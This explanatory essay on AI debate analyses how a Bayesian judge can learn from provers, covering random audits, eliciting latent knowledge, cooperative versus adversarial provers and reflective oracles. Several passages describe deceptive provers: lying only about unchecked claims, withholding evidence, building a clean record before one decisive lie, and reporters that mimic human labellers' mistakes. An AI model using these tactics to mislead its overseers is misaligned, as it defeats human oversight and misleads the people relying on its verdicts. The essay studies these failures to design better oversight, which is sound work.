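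Suppose regulators have checked 1,000 of a company's statements about short-term effects and found them all true. This is strong evidence against carelessness. If the company got a random 10% of its statements wrong, the chance of a clean record would be 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 10⁴⁵. But the hypothesis that the company tells the truth about short-term effects and lies about long-term ones predicts the clean record exactly as well as the hypothesis that it is always honest, so the record doesn't favor either one over the other. The judge could reach a log-loss of nearly zero on the checked statements without learning anything about the others.

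The universal prior may give more weight to "always honest" because a rule with no exceptions is usually shorter. But "say whatever sells the drug and cannot be refuted" has no exceptions either, and a prover following it is honest wherever somebody checks. Which rule is shorter depends partly on the choice of universal machine.

Random audits remove the company's advantage. Suppose a designer audits each claim with probability r, using a draw that the provers cannot predict, and adds the finding to the transcript. Before the draw, the judge must state how probable it is that an audit would find the claim true. The draw has nothing to do with the content of the debate, so the audited debates are a fair sample of all of them, and the expected squared error in the audited debates is r times the expected squared error in all debates. Solomonoff's bound limits the audited part, and dividing by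 r gives

total expected squared error over all verdicts, audited or not ≤ 0.347 × K(μ) / r

where μ now describes the audits as well. If K(μ) is 500 bits and the designer audits 5% of claims, the total is at most about 3,470. Over a million debates, that is equivalent to an error of 0.06 in each verdict. The company that lies only about long-term effects also becomes easy to detect if auditors can examine those effects. After 200 lies, the chance that the audits have missed them all is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 28,500.

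The bound compares the judge with somebody who knows μ and has seen the same transcript, so audits do not make up for evidence that the provers withheld in an unaudited debate. Audits also require a way, however difficult, to check any claim in the lottery, so they cannot cover claims such as the thirty-year effect of a drug that is two years old.

### Finding the claim inside a program

Another weakness of audits is that people write the findings. The judge therefore learns to predict what auditors will write, which matches the truth only when the auditors are right.

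The judge's hypotheses do not distinguish between whether the claim is true and what the provers will say. Each hypothesis is a program that prints a transcript ending in a bit, and only recorded verdicts connect that bit to anything outside the machine, including whether the claim is true. For any such program, a slightly longer one prints the same transcript but with the opposite last bit. If the instruction to reverse the bit takes 10 bits, the odds stay at about 1,000 to 1 in favor of the shorter program until somebody records a verdict, whatever the provers show.

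A designer might instead look inside the program, at the part of its memory that represents the coin. But a program that simulates the world could store the positions of atoms and have no entry for "coin". The universal judge also uses infinitely many programs, which may store things in different ways, so the designer might need a different method for finding the coin in each one.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) give the standard analysis of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One component, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the system takes a given series of actions. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, so that the predicted video looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must in some sense have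 worked out what really happened. The designers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

Two very different reporters would do well in training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. A "human simulator" gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. The designers can train only on cases where people know the answer, and in those cases the two reporters agree. If people label some cases wrongly, the human simulator scores better, because it reproduces their mistakes.

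The same arithmetic applies to the universal judge. Suppose auditors have examined 10,000 claims and got 5% of them wrong, always because of one kind of forged document. A program that prints the truth and treats the auditors' mistakes as random noise has a log-loss of about 0.29 bits per audit, or 2,864 bits in total. A program that also describes which forgeries fool auditors avoids this loss but is longer. If the description adds fewer than 2,864 bits, the judge will come to favour the longer program and will predict the auditors' mistakes along with their correct findings, because this lowers the log-loss that the bounds limit.

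The universal prior's preference for short programs does not solve the problem. Christiano and colleagues considered penalising complex reporters, in the hope that translating a few concepts would be simpler than simulating a whole person. But the translator may have to grow as the predictor's model moves further from everyday concepts, for example from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields, while the length of the human simulator does not depend on the predictor. They thought a penalty on computing time, which the universal prior lacks, was more promising because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

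Christiano and colleagues also conclude that debate would not be enough, even if everything else about it worked. Debate might help people understand much more and so label much harder cases. A reporter that simulated these better-informed people would then answer every training question correctly, but it would still fail to report tampering that relied on something even they did not understand. A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a bad reporter could pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that fit the video.

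Work on neural networks has been more encouraging since then. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews experiments in which simple classifiers recovered the correct answer from a language model's internal activity even when the model's output was wrong. Its own method trains a second persona inside the model to reveal information the model contains. Experimenters can confirm such successes when they know the correct answers, but they don't have those answers for claims that nobody can check.

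Another approach is to describe the evaluator to the model. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, trained a small language model to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right, with rewards that favoured agreeing with the user. Each training prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, and none described a completely strict one. When the test prompt described a completely strict evaluator, the model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% after training without descriptions. Three of the nine runs failed to improve. Harris and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and they had the advantage of knowing exactly how their evaluator was biased.

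The equivalent for a universal judge would be to describe each auditor's record in the transcript and then ask what a perfect auditor would find. But the transcript never contains a perfect auditor's findings, so if two hypotheses make the same predictions about every real auditor and differ only about the perfect one, their relative odds never change.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to build the distinction between what is true and what people say into the data. Their design develops the "scientist AI" that UK AISI gives as an example of a Bayesian method. Measurements, computed results and proved statements enter the data as facts, and everything else enters as a record that somebody said it. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the organisation behind the design, gives the example of a statement that average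 temperatures will rise by at least 1.5°C by 2035. The data record who said this and in what context. Whether the statement is true is a separate variable, and the system must consider its truth as one possible explanation of why the person said it. A user can then ask whether temperatures will rise that much, using the wording that appears in the data only for facts.

This gives the claim a name inside the model, which Solomonoff's programs lack. Whether the name comes to mean the right thing depends on whether facts become the preferred explanations of what people say. Bengio and colleagues expect this because a single fact can account for many people's statements, which makes for a shorter description, but they say the premise needs testing. It is plausible when the sources are independent. If forty doctors say that a drug is safe, though, the hypothesis that they all believe it is safe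 explains their statements with as short a description as the hypothesis that it is safe. Bengio and colleagues also require that nobody has selected the data to steer the system, whereas in a debate the provers' job is to select the data. They leave such attacks outside their analysis.

### Evidence that no prover controls

The remaining remedy is to let the judge observe more. In the coin example, a public register of how many flips took place would help. A prover who hides three of every four tails from a fair coin hides 37.5% of all flips. If the register lists ten flips and the judge has seen all ten, the odds in favour of the biased coin rise by a factor of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110.

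If 37.5% of the registered flips are missing, the difficulty returns in a new form. It may be that the coin is fair and the prover hides tails, or that the coin lands heads 80% of the time and the prover leaves out flips at random. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Share of all flips | Fair coin, tails hidden | 80% coin, random flips hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Heads shown | 50% | 50% |
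| Tails shown | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Hidden | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The register can therefore settle the claim when the prover has shown everything, but it cannot separate these two explanations. Inspecting one randomly chosen hidden flip can separate them. A head would prove the coin is biased, because a prover with the fair coin hides only tails. A tail would favour the fair coin by 5 to 1.

Christiano and colleagues worry that a sufficiently capable system might fool all the cameras in the vault, even if more were added, and that having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from its own guard would be dangerous. For the judge, each new sensor rules out some of the explanations that used to predict the same transcript, but leaves those in which the prover has fooled that sensor too.

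The judge learns more about whether the claim is true from evidence it gathers itself, because it has no uncertainty about how that evidence was selected. If the coin is fair and the judge flips it, each flip gives an average of 0.32 bits of evidence against the claim. Starting from 8 to 1 in favour, about 30 flips would typically bring the odds to 100 to 1 against. Ten million flips chosen by the prover could not do this.

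The judge still has to know how the evidence bears on the claim. Acemoglu and colleagues discuss inspectors who find radioactive residue in a country suspected of a secret weapons programme. Residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue everywhere would suggest that the instruments were faulty or were reacting to something else. Their main theorem shows that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about what signals mean can leave two Bayesians in substantial, permanent disagreement. Each can be nearly certain of learning the truth and nearly certain that the other will not. In their leading example, agreement survives if the probability people give to meanings very different from what they expected falls off as fast as the tail of a bell curve, but not if it falls off more slowly, like a power law.

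A laboratory can reduce this uncertainty by testing its instrument on samples with known contents. Those tests are checked claims, so the loss bounds cover them. The results carry over to the disputed sample as long as the instrument can't distinguish it from the test samples. But a prover can often tell which of its claims somebody will check.

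## What a cooperative prover adds, and whether the judge can recognise one

A prover who knows the truth can choose evidence to help the judge as well as to mislead it. A cooperative prover can pick the few pieces of evidence that settle a question and spare the judge thousands that don't. Some of this help works even if the judge distrusts the prover, but the rest requires trust, which an adversarial prover can exploit.

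### Two examples instead of a thousand

Suppose the judge has to find a threshold, a whole number from 1 to 1,023. Every whole number from 0 to 1,023 is labelled 1 if it is at or above the threshold and 0 if it is below. The labels are verifiable evidence.

If the threshold is 300, a cooperative prover shows that 299 has the label 0 and 300 has the label 1, which rules out every other threshold. A judge that chooses its own numbers can halve the remaining range with each question, so it needs at most 10 questions. A judge that sees numbers drawn at random has to wait until both 299 and 300 turn up, which takes 1,536 draws on average. An adversarial prover can show the labels of 0 and 1,023, which don't depend on the threshold and so rule out nothing.

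*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison for a threshold anywhere between 0 and 1. To place it to within 0.001, a learner needs roughly 1,000 random examples, about 10 questions of its own, or two examples from a teacher. Greater precision requires more random examples and more questions, but still only two examples from a teacher, because the teacher knows the threshold before it chooses the numbers. Two numbers fixed in advance could only divide the possible thresholds into three ranges.

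Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, measure how much a helper must show:

teaching dimension = maximum over hypotheses h of (fewest true examples that rule out every hypothesis except h)

The teaching dimension of the threshold is 2. Goldman and Kearns prove that a learner who chooses which labels to ask for can't guarantee success with fewer questions than the teaching dimension. They also require the examples to work for every learner that only holds hypotheses consistent with what it has seen. The examples therefore work even if the helper doesn't know the judge's prior and the judge doesn't know the helper's motives.

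Some truths are hard to teach in this way. Suppose a drug is either safe with all of 1,000 other medicines or dangerous with exactly one of them. If it is dangerous, the helper shows the one bad combination. If it is safe, the helper has to show all 1,000 combinations, because each rules out only one danger. Goldman and Kearns use a set of hypotheses with this structure to show how large the teaching dimension can get. If the judge already knew that one of the combinations was dangerous, the teaching dimension would fall from 1,000 to 1.

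### What a judge can learn by trusting the prover

Now suppose the prover shows only that 700 has the label 1. On its own, this rules out thresholds above 700 and leaves 700 possibilities. But a cooperative prover who could show only one number with the label 1 would choose the lowest. A judge that assumes the prover is cooperative in this way concludes that the threshold is exactly 700.

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this kind of inference with two equations, in which d is the evidence shown and h is a hypothesis:

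P(teacher shows d | h) ∝ P(h | d, according to the learner)^α

P(h | d, according to the learner) ∝ P(teacher shows d | h) × P(h)

The first equation describes a teacher who prefers evidence that will make the learner believe the truth. The number α sets how strong this preference is, and at α = 0 the teacher picks at random from the evidence that is consistent with the truth. The second equation is Bayes' rule for a learner who knows how the teacher chooses. Each equation depends on the other, so Shafto and colleagues start with a teacher who chooses at random and apply the two equations in turn until the results stop changing.

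In a smaller version of the threshold game, the threshold is 1, 2 or 3, all equally likely, and the prover shows that 3 has the label 1. The table gives the judge's conclusions with α = 1.

| How the judge thinks the prover chose the number | Threshold is 1 | Threshold is 2 | Threshold is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all the numbers | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| At random from numbers with the label 1 | 18% | 27% | 55% |
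| To help a judge who reasons as in the previous row | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| As a teacher in the final solution of the equations | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The evidence is the same in every row, so the judge's growing confidence comes entirely from what it assumes about the prover.

Shafto and colleagues tested their model on 73 students with a game about a hidden rectangle. The students who taught saw the rectangle and picked points to reveal. After adjustment for area, 87% of their points inside the rectangle were in its corners, and 97% of those outside were close to its edge. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners, but students who had picked the points themselves did not. By comparison, Goldman and Kearns's method needs six points to identify a rectangle on a grid for a learner who assumes nothing about the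 teacher.

The students who trusted a teacher were mistaken, however, because a computer had generated their points from a few preset patterns. An adversary could exploit the same trust. Suppose the claim is that the threshold is above 500, when it is 300. A prover who wants the verdict "true" can show that 700 has the label 1, and the trusting judge will accept the claim. A judge who thinks the prover picked 700 without regard to the threshold would instead lower its probability for the claim from 51% to 29%.

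A Bayesian judge can allow for the prover being either a helper or an adversary. Suppose an adversary shows the true threshold when the claim is true and a random number from 501 to 1,023 when it is false. If the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the prover is an adversary, seeing 700 raises its probability for the claim to 91%. If it thinks an adversary is as likely as a helper, that probability is 68%. The judge could instead ask for the label of 699. If the threshold is 700, that label is 0, which settles the claim. If the label is 1, the judge knows that the prover was not showing it the boundary.

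If the judge can't trust the prover, it needs only one more example in the threshold game but 999 more in the drug example. A trusted helper could establish that the drug is safe by showing one harmless combination, because it would have shown a dangerous one if there were any. But an adversary selling a dangerous drug would show a harmless combination too.

A learner that fully trusts its teacher can treat the evidence as a code. In an example from Simon and Telle's *Matching based Parameters* (2026), the teacher and learner list all the hypotheses and all the examples in an agreed order, and use the tenth example to mean the tenth hypothesis. Many models of teaching forbid such codes, though Simon and Telle note recent arguments that the ban is unnatural in some applications. A judge that may be facing an adversary has a practical reason to keep the ban, because the sender can use a code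 to send any message it likes.

A cooperative prover may have a reason to lie. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner that estimates the slope of a line through the origin but always shrinks its estimate. Suppose the true slope is 2, and the learner sees one point at x = 1 and takes half its y-value as the slope. Shown the true point (1, 2), it would estimate a slope of 1. A prover who knows this can show it the false point (1, 4), and the learner will correctly estimate a slope of 2. Unless the evidence is impossible to forge, checking whether a prover is honest is therefore different from checking whether it is helpful.

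### One helper and one adversary in unknown roles

Suppose the same two provers, one cooperative and one adversarial, take part in every debate, and nobody tells the judge which is which. A program that already describes the world and both selection rules needs one more bit to assign the rules to the provers. The universal judge's limit on total log-loss therefore rises by about 1 bit, and its limit on total expected squared error rises by about 0.35. If one of 1,024 provers is cooperative, identifying it takes 10 bits, so the log-loss limit rises by about 10 bits.

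This is a small loss over many debates, but in a single debate the missing bit can be all the information the judge needs. If A says that the claim is true, B says that it is false, and neither shows any evidence, then knowing which prover is honest is the same as knowing the verdict. A judge that starts with even odds on the claim and on the roles stays at 50%. If the provers always contradict each other and keep their roles, the first revealed verdict permanently identifies the helper. If they draw new roles at random before each debate, the judge may lose another bit in each one relative to a judge that knows the roles.

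A prover's earlier answers can reveal its role when the judge already knows whether they are true. *Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) models a child who hears someone name objects and has to work out the right names, whether the speaker knows them, and whether the speaker is trying to help. The model best fits the choices of four-year-olds if the child starts out 60% confident that a speaker is knowledgeable and 60% confident that the speaker is helpful.

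In a simplified version, a knowledgeable helper always gives the right name, a knowledgeable deceiver always gives a wrong one, and an ignorant speaker picks one of four names at random. The child starts with a 36% probability that the speaker is a knowledgeable helper. One right answer about a familiar object raises it to 78%, and a second raises it to 94%.

This works only because the deceiver deceives every time. A more patient deceiver would name the familiar objects correctly. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses relationships in which one party is unsure of the other's motives. The other party benefits from building a reputation for reliability, and in some situations then benefits from exploiting it. As with the drug company that lies only about long-term effects, a spotless record does not help a universal judge tell a patient deceiver from a real helper. If there are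 two provers and the adversary behaves just like the helper until the decisive debate, the judge's odds on which one is the helper stay even until then.

A designer can make waiting less attractive by controlling the stakes. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies repeated conversations in which one party privately knows how far its interests conflict with the other's. When the possible conflict is large, the stakes in the model start small and increase over time.

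How quickly the stakes can increase depends on how likely the adversary is to get another debate. Suppose each debate has a 90% chance of leading to another, and an adversary can profit from deceiving the judge only once. If the stakes grow by 5% per debate, waiting one more debate multiplies its expected gain by 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, so it does best to deceive immediately, when the least is at stake. If they grow by 20%, the factor is 1.08 and it waits. This kind of screening is slow. To keep waiting unprofitable, the chance of reaching a debate with 100 times the original stakes must be at most 1%.

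### Checking only what the provers dispute

If the helper takes part in the decisive debate, an adversary with a perfect record still has to contradict the helper there. The judge can then identify the adversary by checking a point on which the two disagree. Feige, Shamir and Tennenholtz (1990) show in *The Noisy Oracle Problem* how a judge with little computing power can do this. They compare their setting to a court with two lawyers who know the case thoroughly, one of whom wants the judge to get the facts right.

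Suppose the question is which player can force a win from a given position in a board game. If the two provers disagree, each plays the side that it says will win. The truthful prover has a winning strategy and follows it, so the loser must have lied. With more provers, the judge picks two who disagree, discards the loser and repeats. This method works for every problem in PSPACE, the same class that Irving and colleagues later showed debate can solve.

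The method needs the judge to know which prover sent each message. If messages arrive without names, the adversary can give the right answer and then discredit it by defending it badly. Feige and colleagues found a more elaborate protocol that works even without names. They also point out that the judge can settle any claim without knowing who sent what, if the helper sees the adversary's message before replying. In the simplest case, each prover sends one bit, and the judge answers "true" if the two bits differ. Whatever the adversary sends, the helper can choose the bit that makes the answer right. If the adversary replied last, it could make every answer wrong.

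Cryptographers have developed the same idea for customers who pay others to run long computations. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*, guarantee the customer a correct result if at least one of two or more servers is honest, even if the customer doesn't know which. For a large class of computations, one of their protocols needs only one round of questions and answers, and it works however much computing power the dishonest servers have. One-round methods with a single server were secure only against a dishonest server with limited computing power. Kol and Raz (2014) independently obtained a similar one-round result. The approach is also practical, since a prototype in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) handled ordinary Windows programs on commercial cloud servers.

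A universal judge could run these computations itself, but it would still need help with facts about the world. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) considers a researcher who has to choose between two AI models that predict how proteins interact. Finding out how the proteins really interact requires an expensive experiment. In the simplest protocol, the researcher picks proteins at random and asks both provers what each model predicts and what the true result is. If the provers disagree, the researcher checks one disputed value and from then on uses the answers of the prover who was right.

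The procedure therefore needs at most one experiment. A more powerful version can find a model whose error rate is at most slightly higher than the better model's, even when the two models differ on very few proteins. With a single prover, the researcher would need the true result for almost every protein. But the provers may need exponential time.

The researcher must be able to choose which protein to test. Otherwise, a cheat can insist that the worse model is perfect, and nothing refutes that claim until a random experiment tests a protein that the model gets wrong. If the better model is always right and the worse one is wrong about one protein in 10,000, that takes about 10,000 experiments on average.

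Checking disputes takes much less work than the random audits that a lone prover requires, because the judge has nothing to check when the provers agree. But this relies on one of them being honest. Suppose one prover always says "true", and the judge is 99% sure that the other is honest and well informed. The remaining 1% is the chance that the other prover also says "true" whatever the facts are. If both say "true", the judge's odds that the claim is true rise by a factor of 100, and more agreement of the same kind about that claim doesn't raise them further.

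The honest prover must also be reliable. In these protocols, "honest" means following the prescribed steps exactly, so a helper who makes one mistake at the wrong moment can look like the dishonest prover. A Bayesian judge can be more forgiving. If it thinks helpers give a false answer 1% of the time and adversaries 50% of the time, one false answer multiplies the odds that the prover is an adversary by 50. But an adversary who lies only once, in the decisive debate, would then look much like a helper who made a mistake.

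## Provers that no computable hypothesis describes

The helpers and adversaries considered so far all follow rules that a program could carry out. Solomonoff's bound on expected error depends on this because the bound is proportional to K(μ). If no program describes the world and the provers, the bound does not limit the error.

One prover of this kind works out exactly what the universal judge believes, which no program can do, and chooses its next move based on those beliefs. The world might also contain a source that no program can simulate. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that, as far as he knew, nature is not subject to the computability restrictions that statisticians face.

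No known physical prover is non-computable, but real judges face a similar mismatch. A prover that can run a copy of the judge can test each argument before presenting it, while the judge may lack the computing power to simulate the prover. Only a non-computable prover has this advantage over the universal judge, and the bound on log-loss holds even then.

### An adversary that picks the less likely bit

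Some programs stop printing partway, so the judge's probabilities for 0 and 1 may add up to less than 1. Solomonoff's remedy, called normalisation, was to rescale them:

probability that the next bit is 0 = M(x0) / (M(x0) + M(x1))

The rescaled probabilities are the judge's forecast given that another bit is coming. Rescaling never lowers the probability of the bit that arrives, so the bound on log-loss still holds.

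Suppose an adversary knows this forecast before each bit and always produces the bit that the judge thinks less likely, or 0 if the judge thinks both are equally likely. We can work through an example with the toy machine from earlier, which can copy a string, repeat a pair or repeat a single bit.

| Bit produced | Probability the judge gave it | Log-loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| First: 0 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
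| Second: 1 | 3/8 | 1.42 |
| Third: 1 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| Every later bit | 1/2 | 1.00 |

After three bits, the adversary has ruled out every repeating pattern. Only the copying program is left, and it gives 0 and 1 equal chances on every later bit. In total, the judge loses exactly 1 bit more than a judge who always says 50%. That is the most it could lose, because the copying program began with a weight of 1/2.

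The same reasoning works on a universal machine. If the fair-coin hypothesis takes c bits to describe, the judge's log-loss after n bits is at most n + c. The adversary makes sure that the judge never gives the actual bit more than 1/2. If the judge gives it 1/2 − e, the log-loss is at least 1 + 2.885e. Adding up over all the bits gives

2.885 × (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) ≤ c

The total error is therefore finite however long the sequence runs, and the forecasts tend to 50%. If c is 10, the judge assigns the actual bit a probability of 40% or less at most 31 times.

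No computable predictor does much better. The judge loses at least 1 bit each time, so its total log-loss is at least n, but it can exceed a rival's total by no more than the rival's description length. Hence

rival's log-loss ≥ n − K(rival)

Forecasting 50% every time gives a log loss of n bits over n forecasts, so a rival with a 500-bit program can beat that by at most 500 bits in total. If the rival assigned 60% to the actual bit every time, it would gain 0.26 bits per forecast and could keep this up for only about 1,900 forecasts. A computable judge would be worse off, because Putnam's argument shows how to construct an adversary against it that some computable rival predicts perfectly.

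*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) extends the comparison to rivals with code of any length, even infinite. A rival's advantage over the judge, in bits, is at most the amount of information its code contains about the data, plus a constant. To beat the judge by 10,000 bits on the adversary's sequence, a rival would need code that already contained about 10,000 bits of information about that sequence.

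This guarantees that the judge will be modest, but not that it will find the truth. Suppose each bit is the verdict on a claim, which an audit reveals after the debate. The prover has a large stock of true claims that look false and false claims that look true, and each time it picks the kind that will make the judge's current leaning wrong. Somebody who knew the facts would predict every verdict, while the judge ends up assigning probabilities near 50%. If the judge must answer "true" or "false" and always gives the answer it thinks more likely, it is wrong every time it has a preference. If it instead tossed a coin that the prover couldn't predict, it would be right about half the time.

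Some provers would be satisfied with that outcome. A company accused of selling a dangerous drug doesn't need the regulator to believe the drug is safe if the regulator can act only when it is confident that the drug is dangerous.

### Free questions and rule-bound answers

That adversary controls every verdict, but in many debates the provers can choose only the questions, not the answers. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, study the simplest case, a string in which the odd bits are arbitrary and each even bit repeats the one before it. A child would soon see the pattern, but whether the universal predictor would learn it had been an open question for six years, because the odd bits may come from a source that no program can simulate.

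The bound on log-loss doesn't guarantee that the judge learns to predict the even bits. A program that treats the odd bits as coin flips and copies them to the even positions loses 1,000 bits over 1,000 pairs. The judge's total loss can exceed that by at most the program's length. But if the judge loses 100 bits fewer than chance on the odd bits, the bound allows it to lose another 100 on the even ones.

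Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised judge learns the pattern anyway. Their theorem covers any program that takes the string so far, always halts, and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the program makes infinitely many predictions on the actual sequence and none is wrong, the judge's probability for the predicted bits tends to 1. The other bits can be anything, including bits an adversary chose using the judge's forecasts.

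In the proof, each program that prints the wrong bit also describes a string that ends at the first violation of the rule, because that violation marks a definite place in the output. Descriptions that specify where a string ends have a vanishing share of the weight of all programs that print the string, so the probability of the wrong bit tends to zero.

Without normalisation, the judge can fail. For any number n, we can build a string using a computer's rising estimates of M. Whenever the estimated weight of the string followed by one bit passes 2⁻ⁿ, we add the other bit. Each step discards at least 2⁻ⁿ of the total weight, so the process must stop, and the two continuations then weigh at most 2 × 2⁻ⁿ together. The string weighs much more, because a short program whose only data is n can print it and nothing more. For n = 100, the continuations weigh at most 2⁻⁹⁹ and the string about 2⁻¹⁴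 or more, ignoring constants, so the judge is almost sure that the string has ended.

Lattimore and colleagues join such strings and double every bit to obtain a sequence on which the unnormalised probability of the copied bit does not converge to 1. A designer need not worry about this failure, because a judge that knows a verdict is coming should condition on that fact, and normalisation does this.

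Suppose that in a debate about drugs, a drug is dangerous exactly when two readings in its file are both above certain limits, and an audit later reveals every verdict. However the company chooses which drugs to submit, the judge still learns to read the files, because the company can surprise it only with files it hasn't yet learned to interpret. But if the company may leave out one of the readings, the transcript no longer determines the verdict and the theorem doesn't apply. A designer who expects provers to outthink the judge therefore has a strong reason to fix in advance what every file must contain.

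The theorem also gives no limit on how long the learning takes. Lattimore and colleagues left open both that question and whether the judge learns rules that give only probabilities.

### Judges and provers who model each other

A prover that models the judge may be the same kind of reasoner as the judge. The judge would then need a hypothesis about a prover that has hypotheses about the judge. Economists call this the grain of truth problem.

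In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied Bayesian players in a game that repeats forever. They proved that the players learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others actually use. Play then comes close to an equilibrium, in which nobody could gain much by changing strategy alone. But each player's best strategy depends on its beliefs about the others, so to meet this condition, the set of strategies the players consider possible must also contain the best replies to beliefs about that set.

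*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting pays more in any one round but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player considers only strategies of the form "cooperate until round t or until the other defects, then defect forever". The best reply to any beliefs about these strategies has the same form. If the players also consider "copy the other's last move", the best reply can fall outside the set.

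The universal judge has the same problem because its hypotheses are programs and the judge is not. Giving the hypotheses more power doesn't help. Suppose they have access to an oracle, a black box that identifies which programs eventually halt. They can then describe the original judge, but not a new judge that weighs all these stronger hypotheses. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the same happens with any oracle whose answers are fixed.

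### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the regress with a reflective oracle, which sometimes answers at random. Each query consists of a program, an input and a number p. The program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle answers "yes" if the program prints 1 on that input with probability greater than p, and "no" if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

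Leike and colleagues show how this handles a program that queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely to print 1 than 0, then prints the opposite of what the answer predicts. If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would print 0, and if it always answered "no", the program would print 1, so both answers would be false. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

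They then let the judge's hypotheses be all the randomised programs that can consult one such oracle. If a program may never print a next bit, the oracle assigns the missing probability to 0 or 1. Leike and colleagues prove that this set contains a predictor that gives every member at least its prior weight, as dominance requires. The judge is therefore one of its own hypotheses. A prover that uses the oracle to learn the judge's forecasts now has a finite description, so Solomonoff's bound applies to it.

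This changes the contest with the adversary that picks the less likely bit. Suppose this adversary can be described in 500 bits, and it queries the oracle to learn which bit the judge favours, then produces the other. Whenever the judge's forecast isn't exactly 50%, the adversary's next bit is certain and the judge is off by more than 0.5. By the bound, this happens at most about 690 times on average. After the last such error, the judge's forecasts are all exactly 50%, and the adversary's bits depend on the oracle's random answers, which must come close to even odds in the long run. The judge's 50% is then the right probability, because even somebody who knew the adversary's rule could not predict the next bit.

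Kusum uses the same idea to bound the judge's errors when only some bits follow a rule. The proof compares the judge with a hypothesis that obeys the rule where it applies and copies the judge's own forecasts elsewhere. The two have the same log-loss where the rule doesn't apply, so the judge's log-loss on the bits that follow the rule is at most the length of the rule, plus a constant. No ordinary program could implement this hypothesis, because it would have to compute the judge's forecasts. In the drug example, if the rule is 300 bits long, the judge leans towards the wrong verdict at most about 300 times, since each such mistake adds at least 1 bit to its log-loss.

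Kusum's theorem also covers rules that give a probability or only a range. Suppose that whenever a certain laboratory reports a positive result, the claim is true with probability at least 80%, whatever else is in the transcript. If this rule takes 200 bits, the squared amounts by which the judge's forecasts fall below 80% add up to at most about 69 on average, again leaving out a constant. The judge needs no theory of how anybody chose the other evidence. But the rule has to be true of the reports that reach the judge, and a prover that shows only the laboratory's mistakes would make it false. Whether the ordinary universal judge learns such probabilistic rules is still open.

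The judge with a reflective oracle is also well calibrated in the long run on every sequence. If it keeps giving forecasts of around 80%, about 80% of the bits that get those forecasts are 1. Calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative, since a judge that says 50% about everything is calibrated whenever half the claims are true.

### What a shared oracle leaves unsolved

Leike and colleagues proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can keep revising its guesses at the oracle's answers and the guesses will eventually settle, but with no signal that they have. The program lists the possible questions and tries rough answers to the first few. It checks these answers by running the programs the questions are about for a limited time, and backtracks if the answers are inconsistent. It then adds more questions and makes the answers more precise.

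*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this to oracles that handle more than two symbols and shows that the strategies meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. Bayesian players who know the game but not each other's strategies therefore come close to equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match and the other if they differ. Players who care mainly about the current round end up choosing almost at random.

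Dean Foster and Peyton Young had given a reason to think this impossible. A rational player chooses at random only if two options are exactly equal in value, and a tiny random change to the payoffs almost always breaks such ties. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their theory doesn't allow such arbitrary changes, and that the oracle influences the players' beliefs enough to create exact ties. The solution is therefore sound, but it depends on exact ties that real judges and provers could not rely on.

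Players who don't know the game may never reach equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies, each convinced that it would never win again if it changed its habit. One repeats "heads, heads, tails" and the other always shows heads. The first wins two thirds of the time, but the second never changes its play. In both papers, players do converge if they regularly draw a hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and act on it for a while. A judge that only makes predictions avoids this problem, but a judge that decides which claims to audit might not. If its prior favors the view that audits are wasteful, it may never order the audit that would show otherwise.

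The truth can also stay hidden in equilibrium. The two drug companies whose drugs share a side effect can both stay silent about it while everyone, including the judge, predicts their silence perfectly.

The theory also assumes that everyone consults the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, though they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture. Provers that use no oracle cause no difficulty, because the judge's hypotheses include every ordinary computable prover. But a prover with a different reflective oracle might follow any probability distribution, since every distribution is computable with some reflective oracle. Against such a prover, the judge may be able to rely only on the bound on log-loss.

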